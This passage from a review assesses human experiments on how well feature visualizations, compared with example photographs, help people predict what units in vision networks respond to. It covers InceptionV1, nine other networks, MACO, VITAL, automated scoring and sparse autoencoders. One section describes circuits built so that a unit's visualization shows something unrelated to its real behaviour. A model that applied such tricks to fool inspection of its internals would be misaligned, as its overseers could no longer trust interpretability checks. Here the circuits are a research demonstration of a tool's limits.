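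The experiment is weaker evidence against the way Olah and his co-authors work. The four synthetic images in the mixed condition replaced four photographs, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of adding visualizations to a full set. Participants also couldn't follow up a guess by looking at more photographs or at the unit's connections. The squares were so large that one covering the snout covered most of the head. A participant who learned from the synthetic images that a unit responds to whole heads, and not just to snouts, would therefore often have given the same answer anyway.

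## The same tests on other networks and newer visualization methods

Both early Tübingen studies used units from one network, InceptionV1, and synthetic images made by one method. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the photograph-choice task on nine networks, mainly to test whether larger and more modern ones are easier to understand. They used both synthetic images and photographs as references, so their data also show whether photographs still help more outside InceptionV1.

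### Nine networks

The smallest network was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Seven of the nine were convolutional, and the other two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Most had trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two had first trained on 400 million images from LAION, a collection gathered from the web. The researchers also included a version of ResNet-50 trained to be robust to adversarial examples.

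They drew about 84 units at random from each network, 767 in all. More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit, compared with ten in the first Tübingen experiment.

With photographs as references, participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every network. With synthetic references, they scored lower for all seven convolutional networks. The researchers did not test synthetic references for the transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them, and the researchers found one step of an existing procedure hard to justify.

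This is good evidence that the advantage of photographs isn't specific to InceptionV1. The size of that advantage in other networks is less certain, because earlier researchers had tuned the Distill method mostly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each network, so that the images activated the units to a comparable degree, but they couldn't revisit every design choice. Scores with synthetic references tended to be lower for networks that classify ImageNet more accurately, while scores with photographs showed no such trend. If the method was poorly suited to those networks, that could explain some of the lower scores with synthetic references.

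The robust ResNet-50 tested the old hope that a network less easily misled by small pixel changes would yield clearer images, because the optimizer would have fewer opportunities to produce noise. Participants did significantly better with synthetic images from this network than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than with those from any other network except InceptionV1. Photographs still helped far more than the synthetic images.

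Networks were no easier to interpret when they were larger, more accurate, trained on more data or more human-like in their decisions. None of the other eight networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, but the comparison is slightly uneven because the InceptionV1 units all came from the last layers of its modules, while units from the other convolutional networks could come from many kinds of layer.

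The ranking also depends on how one allows for answering by elimination. ResNet-50 scored 83% in this study and the transformer ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the scores people reached with uninformative references, 60.0% and 53.6% respectively, which puts the transformer ahead by 27 points to 23. But subtraction assumes that elimination helps everyone equally, including people who already know the answer. Another option is to divide each gain by the gap between the uninformative score and 100%. That gives (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 58% for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 57% for the transformer, practically a tie.

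### Less extreme photographs

All these scores come from queries at the two ends of a unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues had suspected that synthetic images would help less if the queries were closer together in activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on ResNet-50 and its LAION-trained counterpart, with queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations. Queries at the 99th percentile were still strong examples, since only one photograph in a hundred activates the unit more strongly. The references were still the most extreme images.

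With photographs as references, moving the queries to the 99th percentile was enough to lower scores sharply, and harder queries lowered them further. With synthetic references, accuracy on a harder version of the task fell close to the chance level of 50%. Units that were easy with extreme queries didn't reliably stay easy when the queries were harder.

A unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down. If so, extreme reference images would be irrelevant to the harder queries. The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strong responses. This makes the possibility less of a concern, though a smooth distribution could still come from a mixture of different images.

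I would put more weight on the choice of references. Photographs can illustrate any level of activation, an advantage noted in the Distill article. Participants might have done better on the harder queries if some of the reference photographs had activated the unit only moderately, but the experiment had no such condition. Its results show that people learn little about a unit's ordinary behaviour from extreme examples, whether photographs or synthetic images.

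### How networks process synthetic images

One possible reason for the weakness of synthetic images is that networks process them differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found signs of this in InceptionV1, where the two kinds of image produced similar activations only in the later layers. They also built networks in which a unit's visualization is unrelated to its response to photographs.

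Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The researchers trained an additional unit, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, including half-finished ones. They then connected these to a new unit, A, in a way that amounts to

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

k is large enough that one of the two branches is always zero. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and the program produces a picture of a donut. With circuits like this throughout its last layer, InceptionV1 still classified 68.7% of photographs correctly, compared with 69.1% before. The researchers could make the visualizations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa.

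Their second method needs no classifier. It relies on synthetic images usually activating units much more strongly than photographs do, as Borowski and colleagues had measured in InceptionV1. Geirhos and his co-authors added a component to each unit in one layer of ResNet-50 that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything photographs produce. All 512 units then had nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy on photographs didn't change.

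These deliberate manipulations don't show that ordinary networks contain such circuits. They illustrate the researchers' general proof that knowing a unit's extremes doesn't guarantee correct predictions. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization a useful tool and hope others will develop more reliable versions. The robust ResNet-50's better scores fit their explanation, since a network with fewer adversarial patterns may process synthetic images more normally. However, neither study tested that link.

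### MACO

If synthetic images help little because they are so unlike photographs, more natural ones should help more. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a method called MACO that borrows one property of photographs. Like the Distill method, it represents an image as a sum of waves. Every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. When the researchers applied the Distill method to a vision transformer, the images had far more fine detail than photographs do. MACO prevents this by fixing the magnitudes r at their average over ImageNet and changing only the phases φ:

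φ* = argmax a(x(r, φ))

Here x(r, φ) is the image with those magnitudes and phases. The program also crops the image at random and adds noise at every step. It leaves the phases free because people recognize objects mainly by phase, according to earlier psychophysical work.

Fel and colleagues reused the Tübingen occlusion task to test MACO on people, and analysed the answers of 174 participants. The units came from the output layers of ResNet-50, VGG16 (an older convolutional network) and a vision transformer, so each one stood for a class such as peacock or broccoli. One group saw no reference images, and the other groups each saw four, made with the Distill method, with MACO, or with MACO plus a mask that fades out the areas that mattered least during optimization. The researchers excluded another 17 people for scoring significantly below 50%, which probably raised the averages a little.

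They also moved the second square. In a pilot study with the original placement, it often landed on the background, and people without references were right 83% of the time. In the main study, it covered another object or a different part of the same object. This removes one weakness of the original task, where many trials only required people to find the important region.

The results are differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. Compared with no references, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.92 without the mask and by 0.69 with it. Both versions were significantly better than the Distill method, whose advantage over no references works out at 0.26 and wasn't significant. If people without references had scored 60%, as they did in Tübingen, the Distill method would have brought them to 66%, MACO with the mask to 75% and MACO without it to 79%.

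Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and that the Distill method doesn't. Their conclusion about MACO is well supported for the units they tested. Their conclusion about the Distill method goes too far, because the standard error was 0.13 and the data would also fit a modest benefit. In the Tübingen occlusion test, accuracy was 68% with synthetic images and 60% without references, a difference of about 0.35 in log-odds. A benefit of that size is within the plausible range in Fel and colleagues' data.

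However, no group saw photographs, so the study doesn't show whether MACO's images would be as useful. In discussing its limitations, the paper acknowledges the earlier finding that photographs help more, and attributes it to synthetic images being unrealistic and to people viewing them in isolation. It also warns that making an image realistic isn't the same as explaining the network. If a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate visualization may have to look unnatural too.

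Testing output units limits the result further. A picture for such a unit only has to convey the class, since anyone who recognizes broccoli knows which part of the photograph matters. The Tübingen experiments used units from the middle of the network, which often respond to things that have no familiar name.

### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes a synthetic image whose activations resemble those of real images, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. For an output unit, the real images are photographs of its class. For a unit further inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most. The method records the real images' activations in several layers and sorts each channel's activations by size. It does the same for the synthetic image and changes that image until the two sorted lists match. For inner units, it also weights every activation by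 an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit in question, which should make grass behind a bird less likely to appear in the picture for a unit that detects beaks.

This method directly addresses the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues described, because it makes the synthetic image's activations inside the network resemble those of photographs. But it weakens part of the original argument for optimization, because images that copy the statistics of photographs can include features that merely accompany whatever activates the neuron. How well the method removes these features depends on how accurately it estimates what contributed to the activation.

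The images are certainly easier to recognize. A separate image-recognition model named the right class for 67% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet-50's output units, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues also ran a study with 58 people in three parts:

- Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a visualization fitted a given word.
- They rated how well the visualization of an inner unit matched image crops that strongly activate it.
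- They described a visualization in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the correct class name.

VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two parts. In the third, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher, and its 5th-percentile score was nearly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

The first two parts measure appearance more than understanding. In the second, participants compared the picture with strongly activating images, the kind VITAL had used as its target. A high rating there shows that the optimization succeeded, but not that a viewer could predict anything about the unit. The naming task is a better test because participants had to work out the content themselves, although it too covered only classes.

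The researchers mention that VITAL also did best in a separate choice task, which was based on the protocol of the MACO study and which they describe as similar to the second part. The three-part study used photographs as the standard for judging a visualization and never as a competing explanation. VITAL's lead over MACO therefore does not change the Tübingen finding, since a method can be much better than older visualizations and still be less useful than nine photographs.

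### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that running the experiment with people on all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000. They published their participants' answers partly so that others could develop an automatic substitute for these expensive experiments. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) built one in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

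Their program does the photograph-choice task by comparing images. It uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity that its developers had adjusted to agree with human judgments. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and a set of references E, with + for strongly activating images and − for weakly activating ones. For each query, the program calculates how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

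Δ(q) = s(q, E+) − s(q, E−)

The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ(α[Δ(q+) − Δ(q−)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that the researchers fitted to 5% of the units with human scores. Averaging p over 20 trials gives the unit's score.

With photographs as references, the program's average scores for whole networks correlated with the human averages at 0.98. For single units the correlation was 0.80. The researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each human score rests on about 30 answers and is therefore uncertain. With synthetic references, the correlation for network averages was 0.95.

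They then made predictions about untested units. For InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to do the task. Participants did best on the units the program had rated easiest and worst on those it had rated hardest, with a correlation of 0.85.

The program's only information about a unit is the images it is given, and it doesn't model what causes an activation. Yet visual similarity predicts nearly all the reliable differences between units in the human scores. This doesn't prove that people solve the task by matching pictures, but it shows that they could, as critics of the first Tübingen experiment might have suspected.

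By using the program in place of the human task, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel could score more than 70 million units from 835 networks, with photographs as references. InceptionV1 ranked first, and more accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In the earlier study of nine networks, scores with photographs had shown no relation to accuracy.

Other groups have developed similar substitutes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes automatic measures of properties such as how clear a concept looks in example images, and reports that the measures often outperformed human participants. Such measures can make networks easier to compare, but they share any flaws in the human task they imitate.

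### Visualizations, photographs and heatmaps together

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images because of the problem with elimination. They studied six vision transformers and tested features instead of single units. They found these features by training sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, unlike the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. It is unsettled whether this makes features easier for people to understand. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel made an exploratory comparison using their automated score and found no systematic benefit from two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

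Participants saw one MACO image for each feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and a heatmap of where the feature responds in each photograph. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. The score depends on how the heatmap value at that point ranks among all points in the photograph, scaled so that a point of average activation scores 50 and the strongest scores 100. In the other task, they described the feature in their own words.

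The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the clicking task, the median score was 86 for ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled photographs. The four more general-purpose models, trained without such labels, scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score for locating features and the least agreement between descriptions. Features confined to a small part of the image were generally easier to locate and describe.

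This design is closer to how Olah and his co-authors work than a test of synthetic images alone, and participants in the clicking task can't eliminate a wrong option. The results show that people who have all three aids can often find a feature in a new photograph, but not how much the synthetic image contributed, because every participant saw the same combination. Someone could ignore the MACO image and click on whatever resembles the highlighted parts of the nine photographs.

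The scoring also favours descriptions based on the photographs. A program judges whether a description is plausible by comparing it with crops from the same nine photographs that participants had just seen. If the crops all show dogs' faces and the MACO image shows only eyes, a participant who writes "dog's face" may score as well as one who writes "eyes", even if "eyes" is correct. To measure what the visualization adds, researchers would have to show some participants only the photographs and heatmaps.
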